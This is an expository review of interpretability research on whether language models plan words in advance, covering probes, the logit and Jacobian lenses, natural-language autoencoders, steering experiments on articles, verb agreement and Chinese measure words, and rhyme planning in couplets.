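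### How the reading changes with distance

Several studies have found that distant tokens are harder to predict from activations than nearer ones. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that this happens partly because a model revises its early plans. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses, each sequence starting from a different height. They then used regressions to predict later guesses from the current activations, and measured the strength of planning by R², the share of the variation in those guesses that the regression explains.

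R² fell sharply as the distance increased. The researchers then fixed the distance at eight tokens, the distance from a comma to the third guess after it, and found that R² rose as the sequence grew longer, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues explain both results with Bayes' rule:

P(continuation | context) ∝ P(context | continuation) × P(continuation)

The last term is the prior the model learned in training. A prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text the model would produce, so it leaves many continuations plausible and the prior has more influence. As the model generates more text, the context narrows the possibilities and the plan stops shifting. On this account, early activations predict later output poorly because the model forms a plan early and then replaces it.

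In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and asked them to continue. They then repeated the request with the models' own 64 numbers instead. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first new number averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own, as the theory predicts. But when the true mean was 30, the average moved from 29.4 to 33.7, further from the true mean. For Qwen, the two conditions did not differ significantly at any of the seven means.

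Simple patterns in the output may explain the high R² late in the height sequences. The models always chose their most likely token, which can lead to repetitive output. If a sequence settles into a pattern such as 0, 2, 4, 6, one can predict later numbers from the current state without any planning. The researchers asked for independent guesses to reduce this problem, but the models may not have produced them.

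R² can also be high when predictions are close but not exact, such as 180 when the model goes on to write 182. A high score could therefore mean that the activations encode the exact height, or only that the person will be tall.

### The Jacobian lens

Training the probes described so far requires a list of possible answers, or at least a quantity to predict. Anthropic's Jacobian lens instead ranks every token in the vocabulary. It improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate layer's activation vector *h* by *U*, the matrix that normally turns the final layer's vector into token scores. The logit lens treats the intermediate vector as if it were the final one. This works reasonably well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model may represent the same information along different directions.

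*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* corrects for this by measuring what small changes at one layer do to the final layer. If one nudges *h* at position *t*, the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones move a little in response. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this movement. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over all positions *t*′ from *t* onward:

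*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J* *h*))

The average includes later positions, so a word can rank highly even when the model isn't about to write it. Averaging over many prompts also removes effects specific to one context. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given "The soldier marched into the night," and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, "fight" appeared in the lens as the planned rhyme. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "fight" and "light" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. The model's next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended in "morning light". The planned ending had affected an earlier word,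 as backward planning requires.

Since "fight" and "light" rhyme, a plan that specified only the "-ight" ending can't explain the change. However, this is a single example, and the two words also differ in meaning, so the swap may have replaced a concept rather than a specific word.

In a larger experiment, the researchers told the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. When they swapped the lens direction for the item it was about to name with that of another item, the new item became one of the five most likely outputs in 88 percent of trials. They then built a fuller vector for each concept from the model's activations when it was asked about that concept. Only 6 or 7 percent of the variance in such a vector lay along its 16 main lens directions. Swapping just that part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping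 the rest.

The part of a concept expressible as a list of words therefore seems to have most of the influence on which word the model names. But the experiment measured success by whether the model printed a particular word, which favors directions defined by their effect on words. The remaining 93 percent or so could matter more for committing to a topic or style, which the experiment didn't test.

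Attempts to reproduce the work have had mixed results. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which might make the logit lens unusually effective there. Anthropic published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), and the one by interpretability researcher Neel Nanda includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model.

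### When a category looks like a word

Both lenses rank tokens, so some word always comes first, even when the activation doesn't represent a particular word. The Jacobian lens scores a word roughly by how far the activation points along that word's direction. A general representation of citrus fruit would presumably point partly toward "orange", "lemon" and "lime", and the word it overlaps with most would top the list. The following scores are invented.

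| What the activation contains | "orange" | "lemon" | "lime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the category | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The category and a plan to write "orange" | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| The category and a plan to write "lime" | 4 | 3 | 5 |

"Orange" scores highest in both of the first two rows, but the model plans to write it only in the second. The rows differ in how far "orange" leads the other fruits, and interpreting that lead requires knowing how "orange" scores when the model represents citrus fruit in general. A planned "lime" is easier to recognize because it outscores a word that would normally rank above it. Unusual members of a category are therefore better test cases than common ones.

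The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Among the words read from its activations, "orange" ranked first across a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes near it, and "fruit" also appeared at intermediate layers. The model may have picked an orange as its example or represented the whole category.

Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations* gives clearer evidence that the lens can show a category as its member words. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted a word as present if it ranked in the lens's top 25 at any of the layers where the lens works best. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time. But when they all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few. The researchers conclude that the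 model was focusing on the shared category, which the lens displayed as its members.

If the activations at the end of a line of poetry yield "rabbit" along with "hare", "mouse" and a dozen other animals, the model may have planned only to mention an animal. A more specific plan is more likely if "rabbit" appears without the others. Reporting only the top word isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

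*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (July 2026) used a "lexical lens" to measure how far hidden states encode words as opposed to categories. This method takes the ten highest-ranked tokens from the logit lens at each layer and calculates the share that appear in an English dictionary. The researchers applied it to 2,398 unfinished sentences in three small models.

The share of top tokens that were words differed greatly between models. In Pythia, it was low in the early layers, rose quickly, and leveled off at around layer 10 of 13. In RoBERTa, it was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle, where rare characters and punctuation dominated. In GPT-2, it was fairly high throughout, apart from a drop just before the end.

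A low share doesn't show that the model represents a category, because the logit lens also produces meaningless tokens when it can't read a layer. The researchers attribute Pythia's early results partly to its use of separate matrices for reading and scoring tokens. Nor is a high share evidence that the model has chosen a specific word. For a sentence about the damage to Easter Island's ecosystem, GPT-2's top tokens at layer 9 included "the", "an" and "its", all of which are in the dictionary. RoBERTa's top tokens at layer 8 included "fragmentation", "contamination" and "colonialism", which are also words but together look more like a category of harmful influences. Counting how many of the ten tokens belong to the same category would address the original question more directly.

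### Descriptions in sentences

A tool that produces sentences can describe a plan as "an animal" or "a rabbit", whichever fits better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, takes a single activation vector and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

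loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstruct(describe(*h*))‖²

If the description omits something important, the reconstruction gets worse, so the verbalizer learns to include more of what the activation contains. The finished systems recovered between 60 and 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The loss does not require readable descriptions, so the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 and then penalized large departures from that style.

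They tested the method on the "grab it" couplet, using Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break contained both the category, in the phrase "a verse about an animal", and the word "rabbit", which appeared repeatedly. They then edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break.

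With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers had put both "mouse" and "house" into the description, so the even split between them could reflect either a shared sound or two competing words. Neither rhymes with "grab it", so the added vector must have been strong enough to override the couplet's original rhyme. A more informative edit would replace "rabbit" with "an animal" and change nothing else. If the model then wrote about various animals, the original description had probably captured a commitment to the word "rabbit" or to that specific concept.

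These descriptions may get the category right but make up the specific word, whereas a word list can make a category look like a specific word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer often makes false claims about the text and is more reliable on themes than on details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention.

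The verbalizer is also a language model, so it could infer some things itself. It might guess "rabbit" from an activation that contained only "a carrot", "grab it" and "rhyming poem", even if the model under study had not yet represented a rabbit. Direct questions about an activation make such guessing harder to rule out, because they supply hints. When the researchers trained models to answer such questions, rewording the question changed the models' scores by as much as 10 percent.

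Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, and they checked their case-study conclusions with other methods. By that standard, a single description of the line break is better evidence that the model represents an animal than that it has selected the word "rabbit".

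## Articles, verbs and measure words chosen before the planned noun

Grammatical agreement lets researchers test whether a model uses the information that a probe or a lens finds in its activations. A model that writes "an accountant" chooses the article before the noun, as a German speaker does when saying "die Katze". If an experimenter changes the model's representation of the noun and the article changes with it, that representation was already affecting the output.

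### What each choice requires

Each kind of agreement is evidence only of the property it depends on. As the accountant sentence showed, choosing between "a" and "an" doesn't require the whole next word, only its first sound, which the concept alone doesn't determine. Washington State University's *a/an* (2016), a usage guide, contrasts "an NGO" with "a non-governmental organization", which mean the same thing but take different articles.

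In Spanish, the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the noun's gender. Meaning isn't enough to determine the gender, since "ordenador" and "computadora" both mean "computer" but the first is masculine and the second feminine. The noun's sound rarely matters, although feminine nouns that begin with a stressed "a", such as "agua" (water), take "el". In the staged theory of speaking, a speaker would usually need only the noun's lemma to choose the article.

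Choosing between "is" and "are" requires less information about the upcoming words. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the verb depends only on whether one dog remains. The prompt already contains the noun, and a model could choose "is" based on 5 and 4 being consecutive, without representing "1" as a word it is about to write. Maar and colleagues call this improvisation, as opposed to planning.

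Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun. In *From BERT to LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain that measure words mark classes of nouns by features such as shape and function, and that several often fit the same noun. For example, both "ge" and "wei" can be used for people, but "wei" is more polite. A model that has planned only "some kind of livestock" could already choose "tou", which suits both cows and pigs.

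| Early word | What it depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Whether the next word starts with a vowel sound | The meaning and nearly all of the form |
| "el" or "la" | The noun's gender | The meaning and, in most cases, the form |
| "is" or "are" | Whether the number is one | Which number, if it is more than one |
| Measure word | The noun's class, and sometimes the particular noun | Often, which noun in the class |

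A model can choose the right article without having settled on a noun. Suppose it gives "accountant" a probability of 50 percent, "auditor" 20 percent and "bookkeeper" 30 percent. The probability of "an" should then be 70 percent, the total for the two words that start with a vowel. Once the model has written "an", the probability of "accountant" rises to 50/70, or about 71 percent, so the article also helps to determine the noun.

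### Larger models get the rarer form right

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of prompts and tested Qwen-3 models on them. For the English and Spanish articles, they had Claude write descriptions of professions and objects, then checked them by hand. They placed a solved example before each prompt because otherwise the models often didn't continue with an article. A program generated the third set, which consisted of subtraction problems.

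They measured recall separately for each form. The recall of "an", for example, is the share of prompts requiring "an" on which the model predicts it. Overall accuracy would have been misleading, because a model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77 percent of the English prompts.

| Test | Prompts | Commoner form | Rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" / "an" | 353 / 105 | Above 0.8 for every model | 0 for the two smallest models, rising to above 0.8 at 14B |
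| "are" / "is" | 360 in total | High for every model | Poor below 8B, perfect from 8B up |
| "el" / "la" | 223 / 188 | High but not perfect | Rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose the more common English form. On the subtraction problems, even these models gave the right number when they received the correct verb, so they could solve the problems but had difficulty choosing a verb that fit a number they had not yet written.

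The models in the table had been trained to follow instructions. Their base versions, without this training, were slightly better at "an" but much worse at "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary training text, while instruction training puts more emphasis on mathematics. A model may therefore learn to look ahead for one kind of agreement and not for another.

### Removing and strengthening the planned noun

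Choosing "an" correctly doesn't prove that a model used the planned noun, so the researchers also intervened on planning features. They looked for these features in the activations at "is", the last word of the prompt. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it directly raised the score of the planned word or its opening letters, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly.

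They then ran two tests. On prompts where the model had succeeded, they set the planning features to zero, which should make it fail if it relies on them. On prompts where it had failed, they multiplied the features by five, which should help if the features were present but too weak. Both predictions held for prompts that required "an". As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them didn't help.

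On prompts that required "a", neither intervention had much effect. A model seems to write "a" by default and to use the planned noun only when that noun requires a different article. A correct continuation such as "a biologist" is therefore almost no evidence that the model planned "biologist". The evidence for planning comes from the 105 prompts that required "an", and it doesn't show that a model plans the noun every time it writes an article.

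Alternatively, the *accountant* feature may point partly in the direction that raises the score of "an". If another part of the model raised the scores of both articles, this small overlap would be enough to favor the right one, with no intermediate step from the noun to its article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which left only their direct effects on the output. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm than before, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore seems to pass through other features, including some that specifically promote "a" or "an".

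When the same features were strengthened in unrelated children's stories, the models often produced the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" immediately before it. The noun's influence on the article appears to depend on a context that calls for an article.

Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like the fixed phrase "Statue of Liberty". The verb test makes this less plausible, because "is 1 dog" is not a fixed phrase. Features for the number 1 were active before the verb and fed into features that promote "is". Zeroing or strengthening them changed the verb in the expected direction, again only for the rarer form. These results are evidence against improvisation, since the model was using a representation of the answer itself. But the researchers found such features less often for larger numbers, either because the model doesn't have them or because the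 dictionary missed them.

The interventions don't show whether the model planned a concept or a word. The rule for finding planning features accepts both a feature for accountancy and one for the letters "acc", and the researchers changed all the accepted features at once. The direction of the effect does mean that something in the set favors one word, since a feature that stood equally for "accountant" and "bookkeeper" wouldn't favor "an" over "a". Changing the meaning features and the spelling features separately would show which of them matter.

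The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer active planning features on the "an" prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. The medium-sized models can evidently use a planned noun to choose the article, as the success of multiplying by five also suggests, but they often fail to activate the noun strongly enough.

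### Spanish gender and Chinese measure words

The Spanish test was much less successful. Intervening on planning features had little effect, mainly because the researchers found few of them. Some of these responded to the English equivalent of the planned word. For "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the marine animal with eight tentacles is), such a feature would respond to "octopus", although the model has to write "el pulpo".

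A model that had planned only the concept of an octopus, or the English word for one, would lack the gender it needs to choose the Spanish article. The Spanish result fits the idea that the model had reached a concept but not yet a Spanish noun with its gender. But the evidence is weak, since an English feature could activate a Spanish one at a later layer, and the feature dictionary may have missed features for Spanish words. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that Qwen-3 isn't very capable in Spanish.

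They expected better results in Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well, but their limited Chinese restricted them to ten sentences. Each sentence made a particular noun likely and called for a different measure word. In one, someone hears singing from a cage and finds a bird inside; in another, an artist creates twelve paintings. Features for "bird" and "painting" were active before the measure word. Features that promote measure words in general were common, but those for a specific measure word were often missing.

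The researchers then weakened the planning features of one sentence, added those of another, and counted the swap as a success if the model produced the other sentence's measure word. The success rate rose with model size, from 20 percent to 52.2 percent. Ten sentences allow 90 such swaps, so the best result was 47 successes. When they blocked indirect effects, the rate fell by about half.

The remaining direct effects make sense if some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. A feature for cattle might directly raise the score of "tou". This is one reason a successful swap doesn't show that the model had planned an exact noun. Changing the expected class from birds to livestock could produce the new measure word even if the model had not yet selected "cow" or "pig".

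Some of the failures may not have been real either. Zhang and colleagues removed the measure words from real sentences and had models choose among 172 candidates. Qwen-3 8B preferred the original in only 39 percent of cases, even though the researchers scored each complete sentence, including the noun. Some of its other choices were presumably acceptable, since many nouns take more than one measure word. Similarly, a swap in Hanna and Ameisen's test might have changed the planned noun but produced a suitable measure word other than the one they expected, which they would have counted as a failure.

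Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the choice depends on the noun. BERT, which uses text on both sides of a blank, predicted the original measure word 62 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 33 percent when the researchers hid the noun, but only to 58 percent when they hid the words before the blank and 61 percent when they hid the words after the noun. A left-to-right model produces the measure word before the noun, so it has to anticipate either the noun or its class.

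### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested articles in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose pairs of nouns of the same general kind that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", "elephant" and "whale", or "office" and "school". They tested ten such pairs, each in both directions. For each noun, they used 13 questions that strongly suggested it to build a steering vector and five others as a test. Each pair also had seven more neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

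To steer a model from one noun to the other, the researchers added the difference between the two nouns' average activations at a single position. This usually worked best at the last word before the question mark. In all 23 models, steering toward a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering toward a noun that takes "an" did the reverse.

Steering also changed the planned answers, but less completely. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering made the model answer with the other noun much less often than questions suggesting that other noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions. Maar and colleagues infer that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so a change in one place can't replace all of it.

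An elephant and a whale are both large animals, so a plan that specified only "a large animal" would not explain the result. The vector must contain something more specific, but the design doesn't establish that the noun changed the article. The two nouns in every pair take different articles, so the vector could include one part that promotes "whale" and a separate part that promotes "a". The second part would shift the article even if the model never used the noun to choose it.

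Nouns from the same experiment could separate these possibilities. "Heart" and "brain" both take "a", so the difference between their average activations should contain little information about articles. One could add that difference while the model answers a question about an eye. If the answer became "a heart", the article would probably have followed from the noun.

The models also seem to lack a general planning mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carried rhyme information in couplets contributed little to answering questions.

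### How binding is the plan?

Experimenters can also insert an article or verb that doesn't fit the planned word. If the plan is binding, the model should produce the planned word anyway. Otherwise, it should switch to a word that fits.

Hanna and Ameisen supplied either the correct or the wrong article in all their English prompts. After the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun more than 80 percent of the time. After the wrong article, the best models still produced it in 30 to 40 percent of cases, resulting in phrases such as "a accountant". This happened with both "a" and "an", so it wasn't just a tendency to ignore one of them.

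A model can avoid "a accountant" by writing "a bookkeeper", which is grammatical and also fits the description. In the earlier invented example, "a" would rule out both "accountant" and "auditor", leaving "bookkeeper" as the only candidate. The intended noun sometimes appears anyway, which suggests a strong preference for that particular word. But the model usually drops it, so most of these commitments seem to be provisional.

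Subtraction problems offer no such alternative, because only one number is correct. Smaller Qwen-3 models almost always kept the correct number and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models were much less accurate. When the researchers supplied "is", these models tended to write "1" to agree with it, even if the right answer was a larger number. The models that were best at choosing a verb to match a later number were also the most likely to change that number when the verb was wrong.

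The pattern doesn't hold for every large model. When Maar and colleagues supplied "is" to Gemma-3-27B on problems whose answer was 3, the model never wrote "1".

They steered the same model at the question mark in 80 questions they had written, half with the answer 1 and half with the answer 3. On one question about seven keys, four of them lost, steering made the model write "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. Since "is" alone never led this model to write "1", the steering must have changed the planned number directly.

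The results were mixed over the whole test set. When the correct answer was 3, steering changed the verb in 9.4 percent of cases and the number in 9 percent. When it was 1, steering changed the verb to "are" in 52.8 percent of cases but never changed the number to 3. The experiment therefore provides evidence of planning on some questions, but also shows that the verb can change independently of the plan.

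None of these tests directly measures how long a plan lasts. If "accountant" appears after the wrong article, the model may have retained it from an earlier position or derived it again from the description, which is still in the prompt. One could distinguish these explanations by removing the planning features at "is" and then supplying the wrong article. If the noun appeared as often as before, the earlier plan was not necessary for producing it.

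### A direction for words that take "an"

The experiments described so far started from a noun and looked for an effect on the article, but Kim and Lee started from the property that the article depends on. Their main tests used three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell whether a token begins with a vowel sound from its embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer. To rule out reliance on spelling, they trained the classifier only on regular cases such as "apple" and "banana", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. When they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, a second classifier did no better than chance, so the information seems to lie along a single direction.

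The next test resembles one that psychologists use with children, who can form the plural of an invented word like "wug" without ever having heard it. Kim and Lee created 500 invented tokens by drawing random embeddings that statistically resembled those of real words. They removed the vowel direction *d* from each one and added back a chosen amount:

embedding = random part without *d* + *α* · *d*

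They put the invented token into a Chinese sentence, asked for an English translation, and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". As *α* increased from the value typical of words that start with a consonant to the value typical of words that start with a vowel, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an" in all three models. The preference for "a" at the consonant value was stronger than the preference for "an" at the vowel value, which matches the asymmetry in Qwen-3.

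No model could have memorized an article for these tokens, so each must use a general procedure based on this property. But the invented token is already in the prompt, so the test only shows how a model chooses an article once it has the noun. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must also work out which noun is coming.

### Forecasting the next word

Kim and Lee tested the other part by adapting the linear method from *Future Lens*. They trained a map from the activations at the position where the model predicts the article to the final-layer activations at the next position, where it predicts the following word.

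In late layers, the correct word was among the map's five best guesses about 90 percent of the time. In Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, the figure was 81.8 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for words that followed randomly chosen tokens. The researchers also tested a French and an Italian model, because articles in these languages can depend on the sound that follows. The figure peaked at 94.8 percent in the French model and 91.4 percent in the Italian one, both well above their comparison figures.

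These figures apply only to text that the models could predict. Kim and Lee kept a Wikipedia passage only if the model's top predictions for the article and the next word were both correct. One example is "appears in Multiversity as a member of the Justice League", where "member" is easy to predict. The forecast would presumably have been worse in passages where several nouns were plausible, and those passages would show how a model chooses an article before it has selected a noun.

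The filter doesn't explain the advantage over randomly chosen tokens, since the researchers filtered those in the same way. But "a" adds little information about what comes next, so a model can already guess the noun from the sentence so far. A content word adds much more, which makes the word after it harder to predict in advance. A fairer comparison would use the word after "the", which has the same form before vowels and consonants. If forecasts there were just as good, the model would be anticipating nouns whether or not the article's form depended on them.

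The researchers then tested whether the forecast affects the article. They ran the map in reverse to find the direction *s* at the earlier position that corresponds to the vowel direction. In the activation vector *h*, they replaced the amount of *s* with the average *μ* for the other article:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *s*) *s* + *μ* *s*

At the most effective layers, the intervention changed the model's choice of article in roughly 84 to 90 percent of cases. For Llama-3.3-70B the figure was 86.1 percent. Changes from "an" to "a" succeeded more often (92.5 percent) than changes from "a" to "an" (79.7 percent). In the French and Italian models, it succeeded in 74.9 and 66.3 percent of cases.

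This is a large effect for one direction, but it may have a simpler explanation. By the last few layers, the activations already contain the model's choice of article. Since "an" always precedes a vowel sound, the map could have learned to predict a vowel from the choice of "an" itself. Running the map in reverse would then recover a direction that simply means "write 'an'", so steering along it would change the article. The steering worked only in late layers, which fits this explanation. But the forecast became accurate at earlier layers than the steering became effective, as expected if the model used the forecast to choose the article. Comparing *s* with the direction that separates the output scores of "a" and "an" would help to decide between the two explanations.

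### One property or a whole word form?

The description of an accountant's job doesn't directly specify that "accountant" starts with a vowel sound, so a model presumably has to represent at least one candidate word to choose "an". The forecasts and the *accountant* features both support this and together make it unlikely that models choose "an" from meaning alone.

But a model can represent a word without having planned its form. The choice of "an" depends only on whether the next word begins with a vowel sound, and Kim and Lee changed only that. Their intervention would have the same effect whether the model had planned every letter of "accountant" or still had both "accountant" and "auditor" as candidates.

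The direction may represent that a word takes "an" rather than how the word sounds. The researchers labeled tokens by the article that preceded them in Wikipedia, and kept only those that followed the same article at least 95 percent of the time. A model can learn from text which words take "an" without learning anything about pronunciation. Exceptions such as "hour" rule out a rule based on spelling, but they don't show that the direction represents sound.

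Kim and Lee also asked the models whether the invented nouns began with a vowel or a consonant sound. Changing *α* reliably changed the article but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. Kim and Lee conclude that models choose articles and answer questions about pronunciation in different ways. A person who used the sound of a word to choose "an" could also report that it began with a vowel. In these models, the property that controls the article seems narrower than a word form in the psycholinguistic sense and closer to a grammatical label.

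The words a model writes after an altered article would be more informative than the article itself. Suppose the model was about to write "a member" and an intervention changes the article to "an". If it continues with "an member", it had committed to the exact word and its place in the sentence. "An active member" would show that the model had kept the word but that its position was flexible, and "an affiliate" would show that it had kept only the concept.

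## Rhyming couplets: a planned sound or a planned word

A couplet gives a model more to plan than an article does. "An" comes one token before its noun, whereas in the poems that Ma and Rui studied, the last word of a couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break. The first line fixes only the sound of that word, so a model could start the second line having planned either a rhyme family or a particular word. Either plan would produce a couplet that rhymes, so we can't tell from the finished poem which one the model used.

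### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced what had led to "rabbit", they found that much of it came from the line break before the second line, where features for the rhyme sound fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit". Other features promoted words that contain an "ab" sound, like the one in "grab". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that fit both the sound and the sense only when it reached the end of the line.

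The researchers then changed these features and sampled the second line again, 500 times per experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" found in a different poem. This made "green" a likely ending when they made the change at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

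The words before the rhyme also changed. "Like a starving" leads naturally to an animal, and "was a powerful" to a habit. The researchers traced what had produced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features usually active just before a comparison. Suppressing "rabbit" replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit". This is backward planning, in which the intended final word influences the choice of words several positions earlier.

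A plan that contained only a rhyme sound can't explain these results. "Rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with each other, so a representation of their shared sound would favor both, and something more specific must have distinguished them. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". In another poem, whose first line ends in "light", adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. The representation of a single word evidently overrode the rhyme sound set by the first line.

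Having "rabbit" and "habit" active at once resembles what speakers do when they prepare "sofa" before saying "couch", although the model's two candidates share a sound rather than a meaning.

It is less clear that these features stand for exact words. The "green" feature responds to misspellings of the word, so it isn't tied to one string of letters. Only meaning can explain the "timid hare" mentioned earlier, because "hare" rhymes with neither the inserted "rabbit" nor "fall", the last word of that poem's first line. "Rabbit" and "hare" are rough near-synonyms, like "couch" and "sofa", and here the feature for one produced the other. The feature seems to represent the concept of a rabbit and strongly favor the usual word for it.

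The 70 percent success rate across 25 poems shows that the model will write toward a word researchers insert, but not how often it chooses one in advance on its own. Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from prompts their method could explain, which they estimate were about a quarter of those they tried.

### How a model represents a rhyme sound

A model trained only on text has to learn from spelling and usage that "light" rhymes with "kite". In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) tested whether Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, had learned how words sound. They trained a linear probe to predict from a word's embedding which of 44 English speech sounds the word contains. The probe was right for about 96 percent of single-token words, compared with 42 percent for a probe trained on random embeddings.

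Each sound therefore has its own direction in the embedding space, and one can exchange one sound for another. The researchers asked the model for words that rhyme with a given word, subtracted the direction *ξ* for that word's vowel, and added the direction *μ* for a different vowel:

new embedding = embedding + *c* (*μ* − *ξ*)

With "leet" and the vowel of "let", increasing *c* moved the model's answers from words with the first vowel to words with the second. The model was using these directions to find rhymes.

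They also found an attention head that carries the sound from the given word to the position where the model answers. Replacing this head's output moved the preference between two answers, such as "keen" and "back", by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the next most important component. For "plush", one of the tokens this head promoted most was an Arabic letter pronounced "sh", and for "clean" it was a Hindi token pronounced "een". English spelling can't explain these tokens, so the head seems to carry something close to sound.

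When McLaughlin and colleagues disabled this head and two similar ones, the model no longer answered with a single-token word. It could still assemble an answer with the right ending from parts, such as "l" and then "ush" as a rhyme for "plush", but the results didn't always rhyme. The task requires an immediate rhyme, so it shows what a planned sound could consist of, but not whether the model plans one.

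Hanna and Ameisen found a similar division into parts in Qwen-3 models writing couplets. For a rhyme such as "-ayed", the models had one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d", rather than a single feature for the whole rhyme. Each feature responded to short word fragments with various spellings. A model like this can plan only half of a rhyme, which may explain a common kind of near miss. After a first line ending in "root", for example, the 8-billion-parameter model ended its line with "undo", which has the right vowel but lacks the "t".

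In all these cases, sound comes before meaning, the reverse of the order in theories of speaking. The difference probably comes from the task, because the first line of a couplet supplies a sound, while a picture supplies a meaning. The order in couplets is therefore poor evidence that models generally select words in a different order from people. It would be fairer to compare models with people writing couplets.

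### Qwen-3 retrieves the rhyme late

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for the kind of planning that Lindsey and colleagues had reported. They had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics. Because these lines were new, no model could have memorized a famous second line to go with them. Larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, and the 14B model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme.

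They then traced what produced the last word in up to 100 successful couplets per model. For the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought the features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line. The sound features stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

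The researchers confirmed this account by changing the features that signal the approaching end of a line. When they strengthened these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed the features, the larger models rhymed in fewer than 20 percent of the couplets they had previously completed correctly. The models therefore seem to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line only when the second line is about to end.

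Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these sound features control the ending by multiplying those at the end of the first line by −3 and adding those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, or up to 60 percent counting matches of the vowel alone. The best model rhymes only 60 percent of the time without interference, so these rates are good evidence that the models plan a sound in advance.

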